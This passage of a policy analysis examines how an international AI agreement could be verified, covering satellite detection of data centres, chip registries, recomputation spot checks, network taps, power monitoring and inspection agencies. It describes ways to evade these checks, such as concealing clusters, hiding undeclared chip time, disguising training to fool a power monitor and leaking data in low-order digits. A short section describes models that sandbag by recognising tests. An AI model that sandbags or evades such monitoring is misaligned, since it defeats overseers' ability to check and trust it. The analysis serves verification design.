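The 10 MW limit may also be optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a country. If software wrongly flagged only one building in every thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. The Federation of American Scientists studied mainly sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and doubts that analysts could reliably find even those without already knowing where they were. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of chips and probably uses more than 10 MW. The limit is therefore closer to the size at which a building starts to look suspicious to someone already examining it, and a search of a whole country might miss much larger sites.

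All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Deliberate concealment lowers the odds of detection by an amount that can't be estimated from public research. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that verifiers could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They considered only whether detection is technically feasible, not legal obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone found a violation.

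### What 10,000 chips could train

At 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and one of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290. The same calculation for other sizes gives these times:

| H100s at the site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
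|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

A site just small enough to escape notice could thus finish a 10^25 FLOP run in a month. In nine or ten months it could reach 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs of 2025 probably exceeded. Several such sites working together would be faster, though passing data between them would lose some efficiency.

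The times in the table may be overestimates. According to Epoch AI, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which the H100 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. If the chips still reached 40% of their peak, all the times would halve, and a 10,000-chip site would need about 145 days for 10^26 FLOP. The 50,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would need 29 days rather than 58, so inspectors who met a 30-day standard for detection could still find the run a day after it had finished.

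Whether satellites are good enough depends heavily on how much computation an agreement allows in a training run. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, the strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the loosest would ban those above 10^27. A 10,000-chip site would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, or four with 8-bit numbers, so under the loosest limit a government that could find every larger site would have little to fear from the rest. The same site would reach 10^24 FLOP in only three days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that lowest limit and would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, a rule that satellites could not enforce.

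The computing power of a 10 MW site also varies. Satellites detect cooling equipment, and newer chips do more computation for the same heat. Huawei's site in Horinger has about 4,800 H100-equivalents for every 10 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* implies about 8,400 per 10 MW at the Omaha site today and 22,900 by the third quarter of 2028, when Google will probably have installed newer chips. If the detection limit stayed at 10 MW, the largest site that could go undetected would become more powerful every year.

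Other sources of evidence depend less on a site's size. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still reveal a project that a state had split among small clusters. A 1,000-chip site doesn't look unusual from above, but the records could show who bought its chips.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, though these figures are in H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), for instance, puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

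Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners, meaning smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is still high, since a million H100s in one place could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in three days.

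Epoch AI has since corrected its "other" category, which had been about 1 million H100-equivalents too high because it included Oracle's chips (*Changelog*, 2026). If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, the true figure was nearer 2.4 million. Two weeks later, on 30 April, Epoch AI added chips smuggled into China, which the 1.12 million figure seems to leave out.

Estimates of chip smuggling into China show how much outsiders can learn about a country that isn't cooperating. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The lower end comes from indictments and investigative reporting, which together point to nearly 300,000, and the higher figures allow for undetected smuggling. An earlier CNAS study (2025) covered only 2024 and estimated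 from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

Trade statistics support the conclusion that chip smuggling is extensive. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but the figures don't show where the chips went. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would fill 66 data centres at the 10,000-chip detection limit, and the uncertainty in the estimate is larger than the estimate itself.

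Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. *AI data centers* reports that Epoch AI's map of data centres covered 86 sites and about 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The map began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, that Epoch AI had found the data centres housing only 15% of the world's AI chips, is now out of date.

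Such rapid progress by a small research group suggests that a government could locate most of the world's large AI data centres fairly quickly. It is much weaker evidence that a government could find hidden ones, because most of the sites on the map are in the United States and many of their owners announced them. Much of the missing 54% is probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch AI has not yet studied, especially those below 100 MW.

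### Following chips from the factory

The surest way to limit the number of missing chips is to track each one from the start. Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a registry would follow every new AI chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse permission to move chips anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory the registry could not track. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check its chips against the registry. Chips could also report their own location, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current chips probably aren't secure enough for anyone to trust their reports.

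This is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and dominates the packaging process that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips use. Inspectors could therefore compare those three firms' memory shipments with the number of finished chips in the registry, and a large mismatch would suggest that someone was making chips without registering them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory could not make the most advanced AI chips today, and that this will probably stay true for several years.

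The tracking would still work at thresholds far too low for satellites, because it doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. But every important manufacturer would have to take part. In the year before April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. A registry run by the United States and its allies would miss chips made in Chinese factories unless China agreed to include them. It also wouldn't show who was using a chip remotely. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs something like a "know your customer" rule to find out what they do with it.

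A registry also cannot account for chips sold before anyone was recording their movements, and a sales record may name only the first buyer. States would have to declare these chips when they joined an agreement, and inspectors would have to search for any that were left out. States and inspectors would need to do this only once if the registry recorded every new chip from then on. But a secret project could use any chips the inspectors missed for as long as the hardware worked.

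The stock of untracked chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. That is about a tenth of all the AI compute that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. If governments started a registry soon, it would probably cover most of the world's AI compute within a few years, as new chips came to outnumber old ones. The untracked chips would still matter, because a secret training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world total they make up. At the third-quarter rate, each three months of delay would add enough untracked TPUs to fill 200 data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

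## Checking what a declared data centre computes

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but they can't see what the chips are calculating. The operator could show them by handing over its code, data and finished model, but no company or government would give those to a rival, so most proposals rely on spot checks. Equipment at the site records fingerprints of the data. Later, machines that both sides trust repeat a random sample of the work to check whether the results match.

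### One training run from declaration to verdict

Nobody has yet checked a large training run this way. Harack and colleagues outline a method, and Cankaya fills in many of the details in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers the plan as a draft for other specialists to criticise.

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and an American company declares one of 10^26 FLOP, with China as the verifier. The run will take 30,000 H100s about 97 days at 40% of their peak speed.

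The company lists the chips and makes cryptographic commitments to its code, its training data and the random numbers the run will start from. Each commitment is a hash, a short string that a formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to recover the file from the string or to find another file with the same string. The company gives China the strings but keeps the files. Inspectors then confirm that the building contains the listed chips, wired as the company described, with no other connection to the outside. China now knows what hardware is there, but nothing about what it will do.

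During the run, devices on the cables hash the data passing through them and send China the hashes, while the company stores the data itself. The company also saves a snapshot of the partly trained model, say every 14 minutes, or 10,000 times over the run, and commits to each one. The hashes and commitments prevent the company from changing its account of the run afterwards, but they don't show that the account is true.

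China then picks some of the 14-minute segments at random. For each one, the company must supply the snapshot from the start of the segment and the code and data used in it. These files go to the trusted machines and never to China. The machines hash the files and compare the results with the hashes that China already holds. If a file is missing or doesn't match, the company fails the check.

If the files match, the machines rerun the segment and compare the outcome with the company's next snapshot. Agreement shows that the declared code and data produce the recorded model. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer makes this comparison and withholds the company's claimed answer from the faster machine that repeats the work, so someone who had hacked the faster machine couldn't make it copy the answer.

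Other software checks whether the work complied with the agreement. Adding up the FLOP is easy once the code is known to be genuine, but looking for forbidden material in the training data might require another AI system. Each side's machines run the checks separately, and nothing leaves the facility unless their results match. Normally China learns only that the segments it asked about passed. If there is a violation, the message sent out could also include the hashes of the offending data.

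Cankaya's example follows a single request to a finished model, which is easier to monitor than training. A few hundred chips can serve such requests while exchanging little data with the rest of the data centre, so the recording devices can sit at the edge of that group. For training, the devices have to either sit at the edge of the whole cluster or handle the far heavier traffic between chips.

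### How many segments to repeat

The formula for repeated inspections also works here. If a fraction *p* of the segments is false and the machines repeat *k* of them at random, then

chance of finding a false one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 1% of the work is false, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding some of it, whether there are 10,000 segments or ten million. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use the same formula to show that 3,200 samples have a 96% chance of exposing a record that is 0.1% false.

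Whether 1% is small enough depends on how many chips the state has. The table assumes that the state has declared a million H100s and that inspectors take samples from the work of all of them.

| Share of work that is false | Samples for a 95% chance of finding some | Equivalent number of H100s | Time those H100s need for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 | 290 days |
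| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 | 8 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 | 79 years |

Someone who falsified 1% of the record could finish a very large training run within a year, so a verifier worried about runs of that size should probably aim to detect falsification of as little as 0.1% and take about 3,000 samples.

Repeating the work takes fairly little computation. Checking 300 of the 97-day run's 10,000 segments would take 3% of the original computation, or 900 H100s running for 97 days. If the run were divided into 100,000 shorter segments, checking 300 of them would take only 90 H100s, but the company would have to keep ten times as many snapshots. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up at least a terabyte, so 100,000 snapshots would fill at least 100,000 terabytes. The company could save space by keeping every tenth snapshot and recreating the others when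 China asked for them, provided that repeating the work gave exactly the same result each time.

### Two ways to make the record

Harack and colleagues describe two designs, one using the recording devices in this example and the other using confidential computing. Confidential computing is a security feature, already built into some leading AI chips, that lets customers process private data on someone else's hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains how it works on the H100. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip at the factory. At startup, the chip confirms that its basic software is genuine. It also shields the data from the machine's owner and uses the key to sign a statement about what is running. In a verification scheme, these signed statements would include the commitments to code, inputs and outputs.

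| | Confidential computing | Recording equipment on the network |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the commitments | The AI chip | Separate devices on the cables |
| What exists now | Chips with the feature | Ordinary commercial network taps, but no finished system for this purpose |
| Which chips it covers | Only those with the feature | Any chip behind the devices |
| What the verifier relies on | The chip's maker, and the secrecy of its key | Inspections showing that no cable or transmitter bypasses the devices |
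| Main weakness | Someone who extracts a key can sign false statements | It records traffic without seeing the calculation, and nobody has tried it at scale |

Confidential computing could spread sooner because the chips are already on sale, but it has a poor security record. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's version for ordinary processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the versions for AI chips it reviewed did not support work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Harack and colleagues think that states could install both systems. Anyone cheating would then have to forge two matching records, one signed by the chips and one made by equipment on the cables.

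### Where the checking takes place

Under either design, somebody eventually has to examine the real files. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country, which the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The company would send encrypted files there, and the verifier would send its tests, which it wants to keep secret so that companies can't prepare for them. Confidential computing would let the tests run on the files without either side seeing the other's material. States could build several such centres in different countries and use a second one to settle disputes over the first.

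Cankaya would instead do the checking inside the company's own data centre, on at least three small clusters cut off from every outside network. One cluster comes from a supplier that the company trusts, one from a supplier that the verifier trusts, and one from a third party. All the clusters receive the same files and must reach the same answer. The company's secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But every monitored site would need its own clusters, and each cluster would have to repeat the whole sample. For the 97-day run, each cluster would need between 90 and 900 H100s, depending on the length of the segments.

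A neutral centre is probably easier for a small group of countries to run, because the guards and equipment are all in one place. But it would also hold the most valuable files of several rival companies, which would make it a target for intelligence services around the world. Governments that worried mainly about theft would have good reason to choose Cankaya's arrangement and pay for the extra hardware.

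### New chips or separate equipment

Engineers could design stronger verification features into future AI chips, such as a tamper-proof counter that adds up every FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design whose security circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100. But the paper also cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough of the world's chips had the feature. A programme started in January 2027 would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

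A rival would also have trouble trusting the result. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a secret design, and Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector can't examine the full structure of such a chip without destroying it. Even destroying it might not reveal a hidden backdoor. Cankaya cites researchers who built one by changing only the silicon's chemical treatment, not its parts or layout, and it was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. China would have to trust an American chip's report that an American company was following the rules, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's chips in the same way.

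Off-chip equipment avoids some of these problems because it can be much simpler. A device that only hashes data doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could build it together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might produce off-chip equipment in as little as several months.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a network device with no processor that both sides have to trust. The verifier supplies the part that hashes the traffic. That part's output passes through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends the same light down two fibres, so the company sees exactly what the verifier receives. The company recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the part sent nothing else. Either side can examine the glass under a microscope. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months'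 work by a small team of engineers.

A demonstration device is a long way from a system that covers 100,000 chips. Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty, cost and time of installing network recording at scale are still unclear. Network recording still seems likely to be ready years before a new kind of chip, mainly because it can be installed in existing data centres.

Limiting network traffic may be simpler than recording it when checking a promise that chips will only run inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection would carry a model's written answers but not the far larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. Developers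 keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

### Chip time missing from the declaration

Repeating a sample of the declared work can't reveal work that the company left out of its declaration. Inspectors therefore also need compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the work the company's chips could have done.

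Suppose the company says that its 30,000 chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for 97 days, but they actually ran at 50%. The declared training would have taken only about 78 days, leaving all 30,000 chips free for the other 19. That is enough time for a secret run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the agreement's threshold for declaring a run. Every segment China sampled would still be genuine. To catch this, the verifier has to know how fast the declared work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

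Power sensors may help check what a data centre computes. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a coil around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software was fitted to the current recorded while the chip was idle or running inference, and then flagged anything different. On the test day, the chip switched between inference and hidden training, with 188 complete episodes of training, some only five seconds long. The software detected all of them, usually within about three seconds, although it had been given no examples of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

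That is a very good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because the rate is based on a single alarm. Software could ignore alarms that came from only one chip, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on a whole data centre. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the monitor. The verifier has to record some permitted work on the operator's chip, and the operator can secretly run training during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recorded current used to set the alarm level made the monitor completely miss one disguised form of training. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it on those two would have concluded that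 it was working. The monitor also suits a site that promises not to train at all, because at a site with a declared training run, extra training would look much like the training that inspectors expected.

Inspectors could also have the operator wipe the chips' memory from time to time, which would destroy any half-finished secret model. The inspectors send a random number, and the site's machines use it to generate data that fills their entire memory. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a thousandth of a second for each answer. A machine can read stored data in that time but can't regenerate it, so it can keep answering correctly only if its memory holds the generated data and almost nothing else.

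*Memory Wipes*, a report by the hardware engineering firm Amodo on its own tests, estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the tray's disks are included. Done once a week, the shorter wipe would take up 0.4% of the machines' time and the longer one 14%. Amodo extrapolated these figures from smaller hardware, and has already had to correct them because its first version left out part of the security requirement. All the machines also have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move its data from one to another.

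A company that managed to run secret work would still have to get the results out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a device that would hash all outgoing traffic and overwrite the unused parts of each message, where a cheat could hide data. Some data could still leak, and how much that matters depends on what the company is trying to remove. At one kilobyte a second, secretly sending out a one-terabyte model would take 32 years, but sending a ten-kilobyte description of a better training method would take ten seconds.

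Harack and colleagues suggest a stricter boundary, where equipment at the exit encrypts all outgoing data with two keys, one held by each side. The company couldn't use its finished model outside the data centre until the verifier released its key, so a violation would be discovered before anyone could deploy the model. But a rival government could then delay a product that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

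### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification and think a full version of any one could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed logs of what the chips did | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
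| Sensors such as power meters | An estimate of total work, to compare with the declaration | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few or loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, hacking | Hard for other countries to confirm |

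The layers that rely on people could start almost immediately, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

Weak layers add up, as inspections do, as long as they fail for unrelated reasons. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, there is an 88% chance that at least one will catch it. Layers may also strengthen one another, since a company that has to falsify its chip logs, network traffic and power readings needs help from more engineers, any of whom might reveal the violation.

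But layers that look separate can share a weak point. The evidence from network taps and power meters would probably go to the same trusted machines in a neutral data centre for analysis. If a cheat had compromised those machines, both layers would fail together and falsely reassure the verifier. A government with money to spend should therefore probably prefer a modest whistleblower programme to a third technical system that depends on the same data centre.

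### When the repeated work doesn't match

An honest company can fail the recomputation test because computers round their numbers. A computer that kept only three significant digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right and get 1,000, since 1,004 rounds down both times. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits than this, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs, so repeating a training step, even on the same chip, can give a slightly different model. Checking a 30,000-chip run on a few hundred chips makes this worse, because the smaller cluster has to divide the sums differently.

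The trusted machines could accept small differences, but a cheat could then make small changes on purpose. Harack and colleagues give the example of smuggling information out in the last digits of a model's outputs, which everyone assumes are noise. Another approach is to make the results identical. Cankaya points to Verde, a system that does this across several kinds of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the additions and using more precise numbers. But more precise numbers are slower to process, and companies might have to rewrite much of their training software. Starting each repeated segment from a recorded snapshot at least stops the differences from building up over the whole run.

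Hardware errors can also cause mismatches. If one in a thousand honestly computed segments contained an error, a sample of 300 segments would have a 26% chance of including at least one such error. Repeating the check would reveal an error made by the checking machines, but it wouldn't clear the company if its own chip had made the error during the original run, because the wrong result would already be in the record. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of either a fault or cheating. Without such a procedure, a cheat could blame every mismatch on a broken chip.

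Even a perfect match proves only that the company ran the declared code on the declared data. The code itself may disguise a forbidden task as an ordinary one. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and data as another open problem.

### Models that underperform in tests

If an agreement limits what models can do, inspectors have to test the models as well. A commitment can confirm which model they are testing, but the model may score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, a developer might train a model to do badly on questions about weapons. That training would be part of the declared run, so software that reviewed the code and data might find it. But if a model had learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it, the training record might contain nothing suspicious.

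As long as the company has to keep the committed files, inspectors can check the record again with better tests, and a cheat would have to guess today what those tests will detect. Retesting helps less if the model has already been in use for a year when someone discovers what it can do.

### What is ready now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Governments could inspect buildings and monitor total power consumption today. The paper rates on-chip counters, proof that a company trained a model as declared, and confidential computing strong enough for a treaty as needing research, which means they are plausible but have no working prototype.

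Engineers have since begun to build pilots. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Amodo has published its memory-wiping tests, and Kimpson's experiment used a chip that Amodo hosts, but these results cover separate parts of the system. A working rack would show that the parts work together, although it could still leave out most of the difficulties of checking a run on 30,000 chips.

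The start-up Lucid Computing is paying more attention to whether such systems survive an attack. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to fit 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute with equipment that checks where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute's own experts will try to defeat the equipment, using a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and will publish the results even if they are bad. The project is due to last 18 months, and no results had appeared by early December 2026.

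One of the project's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. For the 97-day training run, an error of that size would be 10^25 FLOP, as large as the smallest run the company would have to declare. Lucid Computing says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also reports Amodo's assessment that, across the wider field, the underlying algorithms have progressed significantly, but work on securing the recomputation machines and safely installing network taps is behind schedule. Nobody has begun testing a recomputation system by attacking it.

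The field is also very small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people largely agreed that the first things to build were monitoring equipment that can be added to existing data centres and a secure cluster for checking the evidence. They were short of money and engineers. They also found that mainland China had essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties, so the people designing this equipment know very little about what the Chinese government would need to see before trusting it.

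## Building the agency and its legal powers

A government that signs an AI agreement needs staff to check the other side, and laws that let inspectors into its own companies' buildings. When the United States signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, no American agency could carry out the inspections. Less than seven months later, a new agency was inspecting Soviet missile sites. Getting inspectors into private companies took longer. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but inspectors did not enter its commercial chemical plants until 2000, because the necessary law and regulations were not ready.

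### Six jobs

An AI agreement would create at least six jobs, which one body could do alone or several could share.

| Job | Example | Nearest American body |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse intelligence | Compare chip sales and satellite images with the rival's declaration | Intelligence agencies |
| Inspect abroad | Count chips and examine recording equipment in the rival's data centres | Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
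| Escort foreign inspectors | Meet them at the airport and stay with them until they leave | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, or the Commerce Department at private chemical plants |
| Test models | Measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon | CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre |
| Keep the national inventory | Record who owns each large group of chips and where it is | None |
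| Answer queries | Explain why a site uses more power than its declaration implies | State Department |

The inventory has to come first, because a government can't declare chips it hasn't counted. If a company bought 15,000 chips and never reported them, its government would leave them out of the declaration by mistake. A rival comparing the declaration with sales records would see the same gap that a secret project would leave.

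Queries would also take up a lot of time. In the earlier example, software monitoring 1,000 training runs wrongly flagged about 20 a year. Each time, somebody would have to get an explanation from the company before the other government assumed the worst.

### How the United States staffed the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988, five weeks after he signed the treaty. According to Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997), the agency still existed only on paper on 26 January. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February, and 40 staff joined him a week later in temporary offices. They held practice inspections in the United States and Europe, then began inspections under the treaty on 1 July.

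According to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, planners expected the work to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year (over $300 million in today's money). The treaty gave American teams of ten people 60 days to visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Soviet teams had the same 60 days to visit 31 American sites in Western Europe and the United States.

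The agency had one division for inspecting and another for escorting. A separate directorate ran the permanent monitoring of a former missile plant at Votkinsk, where up to 30 Americans watched the gates day and night, while a Soviet team did the same at a plant in Utah. Details of the treaty determined much of the remaining organization, according to the Federation of American Scientists' pages. Inspectors had to enter the Soviet Union through Moscow or a city in Siberia, so the agency opened offices near Frankfurt and Tokyo to assemble the teams. A diplomat had to meet every arriving plane, so the embassy in Moscow needed a new unit.

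Having one agency both inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors made sense because experience in one job helps with the other. Someone who has spent a week trying to see inside a Soviet missile canister knows what a Soviet inspector in Utah will look for. Escorting also involves counterintelligence, so the director of the FBI chose one of the agency's three deputy directors. The Soviet Union also put a single body in charge of inspections at home and abroad, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

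The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts the inspections that each side had carried out by June 1994, besides the permanent monitoring:

| Purpose of inspection | American teams at Soviet sites | Soviet and Russian teams at American sites |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the declared missiles | 117 | 34 |
| Watch missiles being destroyed | 137 | 109 |
| Confirm that a site had closed | 100 | 27 |
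| Short-notice visits | 105 | 105 |

The treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years and 15 a year for the next five. By June 1994, three years after the last missile was eliminated, each side had used all 105 visits allowed up to then.

The agency escorted about three foreign teams for every five it sent abroad. Most of the world's known large AI data centres are American, so under an AI agreement with China the United States would probably have more sites to open to inspection than to visit, and would need more escorts than inspectors.

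The agency kept growing because Washington gave it new treaties to prepare for before they took effect. It had 241 staff at the end of 1990, 517 a year later and more than 840 by the end of 1996. Recruitment was fairly easy because the armed forces already employed Russian linguists, former attachés in Moscow and officers who had commanded missile units. Lajoie relied heavily on this experience and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*, made team chiefs responsible for judging disputes on the spot because they would be out of contact with Washington during inspections.

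Most people who know how a large AI cluster works are employed by the companies that inspectors would visit. They can earn orders of magnitude more than a government salary, according to the AI governance essay *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026). The essay proposes a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call up in an emergency. Reservists might work well as escorts, but a rival would have reason to object to an inspector who would return to a competing laboratory the next month.

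### What the AI institutes can do now

The American body with the most relevant expertise is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI). According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks are to test American models under voluntary agreements and to assess those of adversaries. For example, it has tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Such testing doesn't require Beijing's cooperation, but it is limited to models that Chinese companies choose to publish.

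CAISSI depends on developers' cooperation to test American models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let the government test models before release. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to the centre.

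| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Money | $10 million a year | £66 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary, before release | Voluntary, before release | The Commission can demand it |
| Power over companies | None | None | Fines and limits on sales in the EU |

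The AI Security Institute in London has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment. Transformer notes that the documents published with recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. That may partly reflect what CAISI is allowed to publish. In June 2026 the US administration stopped it from releasing its model assessments.

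CAISSI has had other political trouble. The White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April, and his successor left within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials have since asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that three senior officials were to move there. Supporters hope that this will bring the centre more money and influence. But it would be bad for verification, because a president who wanted to hide an American violation or exaggerate a Chinese one could more easily control what the experts reported. Congress and American allies would need to trust those reports, even though China would not.

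The centre's official tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Staff with that task would be in an awkward position if they also had to help Chinese inspectors.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026). It can fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers work on American companies without the US government's consent because the companies want European customers. They would not work on a secret military project or a company that sold nothing in Europe.

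Germany founded its own institute only in June 2026. China's closest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from 2025 and is a network of existing universities and research institutes. The power to make Chinese companies submit to checks belongs mainly to a separate body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires developers to register chatbots before offering them to the public.

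None of these bodies could inspect a foreign data centre today. No agreement gives them the right to enter one, and testing a model over the internet takes very different skills from finding an unrecorded cable behind a rack of chips. The nearest existing practice is the end-use check, in which American export-control officers visit foreign buyers of restricted goods with the host government's permission. The United States still has experienced treaty inspectors, because the Defense Threat Reduction Agency absorbed the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1998. The government would have to train them in AI or teach CAISI's engineers to inspect.

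### What an inspection agency would cost

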